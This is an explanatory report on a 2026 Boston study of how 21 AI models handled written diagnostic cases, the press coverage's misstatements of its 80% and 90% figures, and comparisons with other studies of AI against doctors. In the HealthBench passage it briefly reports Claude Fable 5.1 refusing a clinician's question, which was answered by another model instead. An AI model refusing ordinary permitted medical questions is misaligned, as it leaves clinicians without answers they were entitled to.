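The bias could go in the opposite direction for the differential diagnosis, since extended reasoning made the models in Feng and colleagues' experiment answer too early. But unlike the models in the Boston study, those models could choose when to answer.

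On HealthBench Professional, a separate test of answers to clinicians' questions, the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gained an average of 3.3 points out of 100 when the reasoning setting went from low to high. A gain of that size could reorder the leading models in the Boston study, but most of the gap between their scores on differential and final diagnosis would remain.

The authors defend the choice by saying they wanted a baseline, and Succi says in Medical Economics that most people use general models anyway. OpenAI's testing gives some support to using low settings. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover the vast majority of use. It tests capabilities at the highest setting to find the upper limit.

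Either approach would be reasonable, but the Boston study mixed the two. Nine models probably reasoned before they answered, and two with the same label probably did not. Peter Attia MD describes extended reasoning as a feature the team did not enable, which is right for the Claude models but misleading for Grok 4 or GPT-o1. The study is therefore closer to a test of each developer's default settings than a clean test of base models. That is still useful, but it makes the comparison between reasoning models and other models harder to interpret.

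### Questions with images

Eighteen of the models could read images, and some of the questions came with chest X-rays, CT scans or electrocardiograms. Seven models were significantly more accurate on the questions with images than on those with text alone:

| Model | Advantage on image questions (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10 | 5 to 14 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 9 | 6 to 12 |
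| GPT-o3-Mini | 8 | 1 to 14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 1 to 15 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 2 to 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 1 to 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 6 | 1 to 11 |

The other 11, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, showed no significant difference. The paper gives GPT-4.5's advantage as both nearly 5 points and 10 points in the same sentence, so one figure is presumably a mistake. Its methods section also mentions no correction for the 18 comparisons. With a standard correction, only the results for GPT-4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 would remain significant.

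The models most likely did better on questions with images because those questions were easier. The researchers compared different questions, rather than the same question with and without its image. In the Manual's kidney stone case, for example, the reader sees the CT images just before choosing the final diagnosis, which was the easiest kind of question for the models. The differential question comes before any scans. If the other cases follow the same order, the hardest questions would mostly be text only, which could produce an advantage of 6 to 10 points for image questions even if the images made no difference.

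Mass General Brigham was too generous in its press release, which reported that most of the models became more accurate when given laboratory results and imaging as well as text. In the paper, Rao and colleagues more carefully describe the gains as limited and inconsistent. To find out whether a model can use a scan, researchers would have to ask it the same question with and without the scan.

### How have newer models done on medical tests?

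The team finished its analyses in December 2025, the month Gemini 3.0 Flash came out. The paper appeared four months later. Some of the models were already old, and the oldest had been available for about two years.

By December 2026, the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have published results for any of them on the study's 29 cases or on another medical test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its new models mainly as tools for professional work, coding and computer use. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the latest models on a new benchmark of 206 tasks and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The benchmark covers 11 fields, including biology, law and chip design, but not medicine.

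Results do exist for the models just before these. In September 2026, OpenAI published a comparison across three developers on HealthBench Professional. The table below uses the corrected score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI raised from 63.4 to 64.7 later that month after finding a mistake in the test's configuration, and adds GPT-5.5 from the same document:

| Model | HealthBench Professional score (out of 100) |
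|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost 13 points higher than GPT-5.5. The improvement looks genuine, at least on this test, because longer answers don't seem to explain it. Longer answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria, but GPT-6 Astra's were shorter on average than GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

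The order of the companies is less certain. OpenAI created the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to mark the answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, a weaker model on this test. These choices could favour OpenAI. But OpenAI also deliberately chose questions that its own recent models did poorly on, which should count against them. According to the abstract on Wizwand, such questions were about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool of 15,079 examples it was drawn from. This selection also makes the scores lower than they would be on ordinary questions from clinicians.

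A HealthBench Professional score of 64.7 can't be compared with a PrIME-LLM score of 0.78. The questions and marking are different, and OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning setting, whereas the Boston team left optional reasoning off. The published HealthBench Professional results also include no separate score for the early differential, so they show that the newer models give clinicians better answers, but not whether the models have become better at keeping several diagnoses open.

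Licensing-exam questions can't settle the matter either. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. OpenEvidence makes AI tools for doctors, so Darwin is a specialised medical model, unlike the general models in the Boston study. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't measure further progress. MedQA also presents all the facts of a case at once, a limitation that Rao and colleagues complained about.

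A smaller study from July 2026 is closer to the Boston test. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* used ten written cases of high blood pressure with a possible underlying cause, such as a hormone disorder. Two endocrinologists and a cardiologist marked the answers on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had written them. The median scores were 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.2 and 5.2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

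Gemini 3 Pro was in the Boston study's top group, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between a leader from that study and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly better than both others, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis has much the same weakness as the Boston team's *d* of 2.60. It treats each model's 30 ratings as independent, although they come from three doctors marking the same ten answers. It also covers one narrow area of medicine, in which a model could be unusually strong or weak.

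The most relevant evidence on the early list of possible diagnoses comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, the July 2026 test in which all 32 models scored lowest on this list, called the differential. Mistral 3 Large, which ranked 24th, scored 54.2% on diagnosis, 62.2% on treatment and 36.9% on the differential. The pattern is the same as in the Boston study, but the low scores don't transfer to everyday complaints because the test used difficult blood medicine cases, several of them about leukaemia that had come back after treatment.

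This makes it plausible that the leading models of December 2026 still do worse on the early list than on the final diagnosis, though how much worse is unknown. The 80% failure rate may no longer hold, because models have improved quickly in other fields and the rate can fall quickly once a model gets most individual decisions right.

Rerunning the study would be fairly easy. Each model would answer only 774 questions over its three runs, and most of the work would be marking the answers. Succi told Mass General Brigham that developers and hospital leaders could use PrIME-LLM to assess new models as they appear. Testing the current models on the old cases would be an obvious start.

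Researchers could also improve the marking. Jiang and colleagues propose scoring a model's differential diagnosis on a five-point scale, based on the information available when the model wrote the list rather than the diagnosis that later proved correct. A list gets the top mark if it is suitably broad, cites the findings that separate one condition from another and addresses dangerous illnesses that resemble common ones. Leaving out an important alternative lowers the mark. These scores would show whether a newer model's list had improved in ways that matter to a patient, even if it still didn't match the Manual's answer key exactly.

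## How did press releases and news reports describe the result?

Many news reports followed Mass General Brigham's press release more closely than the paper. The release left out the scoring rule, under which a list with one mistake counted as a failure, so people who read only the news were unlikely to learn about it. The release also contains a figure for the final diagnosis that doesn't match the paper's abstract.

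### The 90% figure in the press release

According to Mass General Brigham, all the models reached a correct final diagnosis "more than 90% of the time" when they had the relevant information. The study's abstract, which the Yale neurologist Steven Novella quotes in Science-Based Medicine, gives failure rates of 0.09 to 0.39 for the final diagnosis. The best model therefore got 91% of these questions fully right, and the worst got 61%.

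Partial credit could explain the difference. If a wrong pick from ten options still earns 80%, the worst model, with 39% of its answers wrong, would score about 92% (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.8), and the best would score about 98%. Every model would then be above 90%, as the hospital said. With five options per question, the worst model would score only 84%, so this explanation works only if the lists of options were fairly long. Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on final diagnosis and management at about 85% to 95%, which is close enough to make partial credit the most likely explanation. But someone at the hospital may instead have applied the best model's 91% to all 21.

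If the 90% includes partial credit, the hospital compared a lenient score for the end of the case with a strict score for the beginning. The models did much better at the end of the case under either scoring method, so the hospital did not need to mix the two.

Fierce Healthcare (*Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*), TechTarget and Medical Economics all repeated the 90% figure next to the 80% one. Medical Economics added that the researchers see the difference between the two as "the gap between a search engine and a clinician". The change in scoring rule probably explains some of that difference.

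### Inconsistencies in the abstract

The failure rates in the abstract are also hard to reconcile with each other and with the body of the paper. In the passage Novella quotes, failure rates for the differential "exceeded 0.80" in all models, but the range next to that figure is 0.90 to 1.00. In the body, Rao and colleagues write "often exceeding 0.80", which suggests that some models did better than that.

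If the range in the abstract is right, even the best model failed on nine lists in ten, and at least one model never gave a fully correct list. Those rates would be close to the failure rate of about 94% in the ten-option calculation. The well-known 80% figure would then be too low, even by the paper's own strict measure. Becker's Hospital Review stated that the rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. That figure may be the top of the range in the abstract, which would be a simpler explanation than a result from a small age group.

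The abstract is also more positive about images than the results are. It describes performance with images as "robust" and states that most models improved with them, but in the results only seven of 18 improved significantly. The hospital's press release repeated the abstract's stronger claim, and HealthDay, Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget passed it on.

### How an imperfect list became a missed diagnosis

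The paper defines the failure rate as the share of questions "not answered fully correctly", but the press release said the models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis". The word "appropriate" changes the meaning, because a list of possible diagnoses can be appropriate for a doctor to work from and still fail under the study's rule.

News reports then dropped the list. Becker's wrote in its headline that chatbots "miss initial diagnoses" 80% of the time, although it correctly described the task in the article's first sentence as generating a list of possible diagnoses. Iraola Iribarren (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* that the models failed to produce "an appropriate early diagnosis". The Euronews headline is particularly confusing because doctors often use "primary diagnosis" for a patient's main illness.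 That is much closer to the final diagnosis, which the models were good at.

Rai (2026), in *Relying on AI for health advice?*, went further, writing in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions" in over 80% of early cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a Washington Post report in which the models "got it wrong 80% of the time". The OECD's database of AI incidents includes an entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), with a summary labelled "AI generated" that refers to "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases". The OECD notes on the page that the entries do not represent its official views.

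A misdiagnosis is a wrong answer about which illness the patient has, and the failure rate for these lists doesn't measure that.

The reports also understated how much information the models had. Mass General Brigham said that the researchers began with basics like age, gender and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results. That outline is fair, but it gives the impression that the models had to write their lists from the symptoms alone. In the Manual's cases, the differential question comes after the physical examination. Becker's wrote that the lists were "based on initial patient symptoms", and The New Daily (2026) that the models had "only basic details". The Post's example of a typical prompt mentioned only a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain.

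Succi encouraged this picture when he told Medical Economics that a doctor at the differential stage may have "just a one-line complaint from a patient". He was describing medical practice, where that does happen, but he said it in an answer about the study's findings, so most readers would take it as a description of the test.

### What individual reports got right and left out

HealthDay and Hall, who covered the study for the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, avoided the 90% problem by using the abstract's figures. Both reported failure rates above 80% for the differential and below 40% for the final diagnosis. These figures at least come from the same scoring rule, though neither report explained it. Becker's used the same figures in the body of its article and added that the best models failed on 9% of final diagnoses. It also reported that the analysis ran from January to December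 2025 and that the researchers had switched off web search and other add-on features.

Fierce Healthcare was more careful about the study's limits. It noted that search and reasoning settings were disabled, that the models might have seen the cases before, and that they had no added tools. But the same article also included the hospital's 90% figure.

Iraola Iribarren's article is better than its headline. It gives success rates for the final diagnosis of "around 60% to over 90% depending on the model", which agrees with the abstract and contradicts the release. It also explains that the models received the next batch of information even when their lists had failed. But it describes the models as "the latest available versions", and Medical Economics and TechTarget used similar words. Mass General Brigham had written that they were the latest "at the time of submission", but even that overstated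 how recent they were, since ten of the 21 models dated from 2024.

The Post was the only one of these outlets to ask the companies for comment. OpenAI and Google declined, and DeepSeek and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that its usage policy classes medical diagnosis as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review the output. The Post also noted that companies had updated many of the models since the tests. Its report was weaker on the study itself. It described both the Boston paper and an audit of medical misinformation in *BMJ Open* as real-world tests in which people posed open-ended and closed questions. That description fits the audit, but the Boston team used written teaching cases and had software send the questions to most of the models. The Post also wrote that the paper gave the models "failing grades", without mentioning that their overall accuracy was 81%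 to 90%.

Rai's article has the most errors. It wrongly lists Meta among the companies whose models the researchers tested. It reports that the correct answer was often on the list but not ranked first, although the order of a list had no effect on its score. It also says that AI "tends to generate multiple possibilities", which is nearly the opposite of what Rao and colleagues concluded. It presents the study as part of a pattern in which doctors outperform AI, but no doctors took the test. The article does give the right figures for the final diagnosis, including that only the best models scored above 90%.

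Tangermann misunderstood the study's design in *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI*, an article published by the technology site Futurism. The article describes the early stage as cases with ambiguous symptoms and the later stage as "more straightforward cases", but the models were given the same 29 cases throughout. Tangermann also wrote that the models "still failed 40 percent of the time" at the later stage. In the paper, every model failed less than 40% of the time at that stage, and the best one failed 9% of the time.

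The Post and Tangermann both reported a survey finding that 14% of people who use AI for health advice had skipped a medical visit because of it. The Post put this at about 14 million Americans, and Tangermann at just over nine million. Tangermann's figure looks more accurate, since 14% of the 66 million users Tangermann cited is 9.2 million.

The Week's *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026) has a headline about a "50% error risk", but none of the study's main results is close to 50%. The number may have come from the *BMJ Open* audit, in which the chatbots answered just over half of the questions correctly.

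The newsletter Peter Attia MD gave the fullest account. It explained that the failure rate gives no partial credit, reported the 75% accuracy alongside the 80% failure rate, and said the study was not designed to compare models with doctors. It also called the results a baseline for models without search, reference documents or extended reasoning. Its main illustration is less reliable. It compares the models to a cook who tastes tomato, basil, mozzarella and bread, says "pizza", and can't think of other dishes. If the models saw the Manual's answer options, as they probably did, a closer comparison would be a cook who is given a menu and has to cross off the dishes that don't fit.

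2 Minute Medicine, a digest for clinicians, also gave the definition of the failure rate, in a few words that a short news report would have had room for.

| Report | Result for the final diagnosis | Scoring rule explained | Said no doctors were compared | Said reasoning settings were off | Said when the tests took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthDay | Failure below 40% | No | No | No | No |
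| Hall | Failure below 40% | No | No | No | No |
| Becker's Hospital Review | Failure below 40%, best 9% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fierce Healthcare | All models above 90% correct | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iraola Iribarren | About 60% to over 90% correct | No | No | No | No |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | No figure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rai | Failure below 40% | No | No | No | No |
| Tangermann | "Failed 40 percent" | No | No | No | No |
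| Peter Attia MD | Failure below 40%, accuracy about 85% to 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these reports pointed out that the release and the abstract disagree, and none of them appears to carry a correction.

### What outside experts made of it

Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner who reviewed the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, thought it was robust and well designed. She praised the number of models, the realistic cases, the new score and the volume of data, more than 16,000 responses. She also listed more limits than any of the news reports did. She said that written cases leave out the conversation with the patient, that the models may have seen the material in training and had no tools, that the students' marking was partly subjective, and that other researchers have yet to validate PrIME-LLM widely. She also warned that the study can't show what happens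 to real patients.

She advises the public to use chatbots with caution and see a professional about any health problem, which is sensible and doesn't depend much on the exact failure rate. Some of her other conclusions go beyond the data. She wrote that the study highlights hallucinations and a tendency to give conclusions without justifying them, but it measured neither. She also took the study as evidence that good results on closed questions don't guarantee sound reasoning. That may be true, but the Manual's questions are also closed. The total of 16,254 responses is less impressive than it sounds, since perhaps only 29 of the 258 questions were about the differential. Her review doesn't mention the all-or-nothing rule or the lack of a comparison with doctors, which matter more to the 80% figure than most of the limits she lists.

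Novella was harsher, quoting the failure rates and concluding that LLMs are "barely at the competency level", which is not enough to practise medicine. He uses competence to mean the level of a doctor at the end of the first year of training, who knows what to do in perhaps 95% of cases as long as nothing unusual comes up. He ranks expertise and then mastery above it.

The study's figures don't show where the models fall on that scale. A doctor can know what to do for a patient without reproducing a textbook's list exactly, and nobody knows how many of the 29 lists a first-year doctor would get fully right, though the number might be small. Novella may still be right about the models, since he also draws on 30 years of teaching medicine, but the paper adds little support for such a specific judgment.

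His better argument is that a written case comes "tied in a bow", as medical teachers know, because someone who knows the outcome has already picked out the important facts. He suspects that LLMs would do far worse with the noisy, incomplete information in a real clinic. The study can't confirm this, but his argument is a good reason not to treat even the final diagnosis scores as a forecast of performance with patients. He is less convincing when he suggests that LLMs can be good at estimating how a test result changes the probability of a disease, because models fell short of experienced doctors on script concordance tests.

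In the Post's report, Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai, said the gap between early and final diagnosis exposes a major weakness. He thinks chatbots mostly match patterns, which works badly when information is scarce, whereas people reason their way through. The scores are compatible with his explanation, but also with the other explanations for the gap, so they can't show that pattern matching is the cause.

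In *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, quoted the paper's conclusion accurately but mistook its 29 cases for 29 questions. He argued that this paper and three other recent studies, each in a different journal, had reached essentially the same conclusion. The other three were the *BMJ Open* audit, the experiment by Bean and colleagues with members of the public, and a study in which ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

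All four are reasons not to rely on a chatbot alone, and Marcus is right to group them for that purpose, but they found different faults. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, The New Daily reports, the chatbots got the right answer almost 95% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 35% of the time. The problem was mainly in the conversation between person and chatbot. The 95% is easier to reconcile with the Boston result when the 80% is read as the share of early cases in which the chatbots' lists were not fully correct. It would be very hard to explain if chatbots had missed the illness in 80% of those cases.

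### Letters, corrections and later papers

By December 2026 there seem to have been no letters to the journal about the paper, no correction and no reply from the researchers. HealthDay's summary includes a link labelled "Editorial", so the journal may have published a commentary alongside the paper. A correction would be useful, at least to settle the range of the differential failure rate and the number of models that improved with images.

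Later researchers have mostly repeated the result without examining it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, an October 2026 review, reports that the study found "a consistent failure mode of premature diagnostic closure". The review presents this as a measurement, but it is an interpretation that Rao and colleagues proposed. Their paper's main text does not report how many lists were too short.

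Jiang and colleagues were more careful, citing the study only for the finding that models were weaker on the differential than on the final diagnosis. In their own marking scheme, they ask for an answer key that identifies acceptable alternatives. They also mention H-DDx, a scoring method that gives partial credit for a diagnosis closely related to the correct one. They don't criticise the Boston team, but a study that followed their advice would not mark a list as a failure for one debatable omission.

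A reporter in April 2026 could have described the finding accurately in about a hundred words:

Researchers at a Boston hospital network gave 21 general-purpose AI models 29 written teaching cases. Before receiving any test results, the models had to list the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Fewer than one answer in five matched the experts' answer key exactly, although the answers were about 75% right on average. Once the models had the test results, they picked the right illness 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. No doctors took the same test, and companies have since released newer versions of many of the models.

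## How can this result stand beside studies in which AI beat doctors?

On 30 April 2026, 17 days after the Mass General Brigham study came out, *Science* published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI model made better early diagnoses than two doctors. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, another Boston hospital. At triage, when a nurse first assesses a patient, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one or something very close for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors.

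Differences in scoring explain much of the contrast. Brodeur's team checked whether the patient's illness was on a short list, whereas the 80% figure comes from checking whether a list matched an answer key exactly. Unlike the Mass General Brigham team, the *Science* team also tested doctors. A better model can't explain the contrast, because Rao and colleagues also tested o1 among their 21 models.

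### No doctors took the Mass General Brigham test

Rao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that their PrIME-LLM score is "not intended to establish equivalence or inferiority relative to clinicians".

Peter Brodeur, co-first author of the *Science* paper, said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that humans "should be the ultimate baseline" for performance and safety. That is a reasonable standard for a tool that would do part of a doctor's job, but the 80% figure has no human baseline.

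Doctors can also do badly when only a perfect answer counts, as one of the *Science* experiments shows. It used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a course in clinical reasoning. Each case had four stages, and markers scored each written answer out of ten for how well it set out the reasoning. Attending physicians got full marks on 28 of 80 answers, and residents on 16 of 72. If anything less than full marks counted as a failure, their failure rates would be 65% and 78%.

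Those figures don't predict how doctors would do on the Manual's cases, because the markers judged written reasoning, not whether a list was complete. But experienced doctors can evidently fail a strict test most of the time. The model in that experiment, o1-preview, got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, so models don't always score badly under a strict rule.

### Emergency patients at a second Boston hospital

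An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the method. The researchers selected 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency visits. The hospital had admitted all of them to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published paper analyzes 76 of these cases and no longer uses the word "superhuman" in its title or abstract.

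The team divided each patient's record into three stages:

- At triage, the record had the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note, urgency rating and presumptive diagnosis.
- After the emergency doctor's assessment, it had that doctor's history, examination and reasoning, plus blood results and imaging reports.
- At admission, it had the ward or intensive care team's notes, including their assessment and plan.

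At each stage, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine wrote lists of possible diagnoses, capped at five. Two other attending physicians had already read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded every list on the Bond scale, where 5 means that the exact diagnosis is on the list and 4 means that something very close is. The table shows how often each list scored 4 or 5:

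| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients, while the two doctors succeeded with 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

The doctors gained more from the extra information than the model did. Between triage and admission, the two doctors' scores rose by 24 and 20 percentage points, while o1's rose by 14. This fits poorly with Rao and colleagues' preferred explanation, that doctors cope well with uncertainty and models are brittle. If that were generally true, the doctors should have done relatively well at triage. Two doctors are a very small sample, though, and by admission the notes included the hospital team's opinion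 about the diagnosis, which the doctors or the model could have copied into their lists of diagnoses.

The cases also have an advantage over the Manual's because they came from private hospital records, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training.

### How well did the blinding work?

A model's list of diagnoses usually looks different from a doctor's, so Brodeur and colleagues used software to hide the source. It extracted each diagnosis, spelled out abbreviations and put everything into the same format. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error.

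Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful. One grader correctly identified the source of 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. The other was right about 3.1% and couldn't tell for 94.4%. If these are shares of all the lists, the first grader was right nearly every time they guessed. The blinding would then have failed for those lists, which could have biased the scores, but probably not enough to create a 12-point lead.

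The grading was less consistent. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. One of them, Adam Rodman, was also a senior author of the paper. Adding a grader from outside the team would have made the result more convincing, particularly when deciding what counts as "very close".

### The other five experiments

The rest of the paper used written cases and o1-preview, an earlier release of the same model. For most of these tasks, the doctors' scores came from previous studies.

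| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors with ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out the reasoning in 20 virtual cases (share with full marks) | 98% | 59% | 35% for attending physicians, 22% for residents |
| Deciding on management in 5 cases (median score) | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing 6 unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The lead in the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant. With so few cases, even a gap of about 20 points could be due to chance.

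The largest set was the 143 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Brodeur and colleagues could compare the model with doctors on 101 of them, and the model did better on both its first answer and its top ten. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases they scored for testing. Its diagnostic accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That difference could be due to chance, so memorised cases probably didn't account for much of its success.

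The remaining task was to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test. The model was compared with 553 practitioners, mostly doctors, whose estimates varied much more than the model's, but neither was reliably accurate. In the pneumonia case, according to the figures in the 2024 version, the reference range before any test was 25% to 42%. The practitioners' median estimate was 80% and o1-preview's was 70%. In another case, a patient with almost no chance of a urinary infection tested positive, and the true probability was still no higher than about 8%. The practitioners' estimate was 80% and the model's was 90%.

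Errors like these would affect answers to the Manual's question about which conditions "cannot be excluded". A doctor or model that overestimates probabilities that much will tend to keep too many conditions on the list.

For 18 of the virtual cases, experts had named the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. At triage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents included. Brodeur and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. The sample was small, but the result deserves more attention than the headline figures because this measure is the one most closely tied to patient safety.

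### What critics said about the emergency result

The study tested two internal medicine doctors and no emergency doctors, although news outlets reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points this out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* on You Can Know Things. The two doctors would normally see these patients at admission, the one stage where the model had no significant lead. Panthagani later noted that NPR and TechCrunch had changed their headlines.

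Panthagani's second objection is that the task doesn't match an emergency doctor's first job, which is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. When listing five possible diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, the doctor may include a heart attack and leave off heartburn, although heartburn is more common. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list fails, even though the doctor did the right thing. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions.

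Both points are fair, but they would affect the doctors' scores in opposite ways. Emergency doctors have more practice working with little information, which should raise their scores. They also fill their lists with rare emergencies, which should lower their scores under this rule. Testing them might therefore have widened the model's lead. That would be a good reason to change the rule, but it also means that the right specialists would not necessarily have beaten the model.

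The sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted, so the test did not measure how well a model picks out the few dangerous cases among people who can safely go home. Panthagani adds that the model did not have to gather information, because nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients. The Manual's cases did not require a model to gather information either.

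Five outside experts commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the paper was excellent but its press release too optimistic, because the doctors and the model gave second opinions from records rather than making decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that there was no analysis of which patients the model got wrong. A good average would not be reassuring if the errors were concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival medical model, called the evaluation "exemplary" but thought AI was not ready to take over in emergency rooms.

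In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), researchers who wrote a commentary on the paper for *Science* stress that clinical work also involves examining patients, listening to them and taking responsibility for what happens. The study's own researchers say much the same. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman told Narang (2026) that the result shows good diagnostic scores are "not just an artifact" of written cases. Rodman did not think it showed that using the model would improve anyone's care, and described the model's role as a second set of eyes.

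### Real patients before a clinic visit

Brodeur and Rodman also worked on a study of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess between April and November 2025. This study is closer than the emergency study to what people do at home, because AMIE had to get the story from the patient.

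One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician. A doctor watched every chat, ready to step in. No chat met the criteria for stopping, but the doctors made clarifications or corrections in three. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study also excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints.

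Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records to establish each patient's diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was in AMIE's first seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was in the first three for 73 patients and came first for 55.

Other doctors rated the quality of AMIE's lists and the clinicians' lists without being told which was whose, and found no significant difference. They also rated the two sets of management plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but thought the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

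The comparison was uneven, and some of the differences favoured the clinicians. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. They also received AMIE's transcript and list before the appointment, and in about three quarters of the surveys they returned, clinicians reported having been able to read them. Because a clinician's list could include AMIE's ideas, the study can't show how well the clinicians would have done alone.

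This also affects the 90% figure. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference answer was a clinician's judgment. If AMIE's list influenced that judgment, the list was partly scored against itself. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis, but not significantly so.

The researchers cut both lists for each patient to the length of the shorter one to disguise their source. AMIE's lists were usually longer, so the raters often didn't see its later suggestions. The cuts may have removed some correct diagnoses, but they also prevented any penalty for listing too many. The raters still guessed the source for 84% of the patients and were right for 59% of all patients, or about 70% of their guesses. The imperfect disguise is more concerning because Google funded the study and employed many of its authors.

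One finding from Brodeur and colleagues supports the Mass General Brigham team. They used another AI model to track AMIE's working list of diagnoses through each conversation. When AMIE ended up with the right diagnosis, its list was usually promising from the first exchange and improved with more questions. When it ended up with the wrong one, more questions didn't improve the list, but its confidence still rose. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably reflects premature closure, which Rao and colleagues blame for poor early lists, and add that studies of doctors have found the same pattern.

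### Advice for nurses in Kenya

The largest comparison with human doctors comes from Kenya. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 situations that Kenyan nurses had written up from their own experience. Fifty-one doctors, more than half with less than a year's experience, wrote advice for the nurse, with up to three possible diagnoses where appropriate. Five AI models answered the same questions. Six family physicians then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects, without being told who or what had written them.

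The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the 11 measures. For alignment with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models 4.25 to 4.72. The gap was widest for including critical information, where the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. The two groups scored about the same on avoiding irrelevant content and demographic bias. The paper also cites a study in Rwanda that found a similar advantage for AI models.

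These scores are a weaker measure of diagnostic skill than they appear. The doctors wrote their answers by hand, at a median of 100 words, and gave the kind of practical advice they would normally give a trained nurse. The models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can include more precautions, and its length also shows whether a doctor or a model wrote it. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the two tasks were not meant to be equivalent.

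The raters also often disagreed with each other, and for some aspects their agreement was no better than chance. However, the researchers removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors before drawing the sample, which should have helped the doctors. The models' lead is probably too large to be due to length alone, but the study has no separate score for the list of possible diagnoses.

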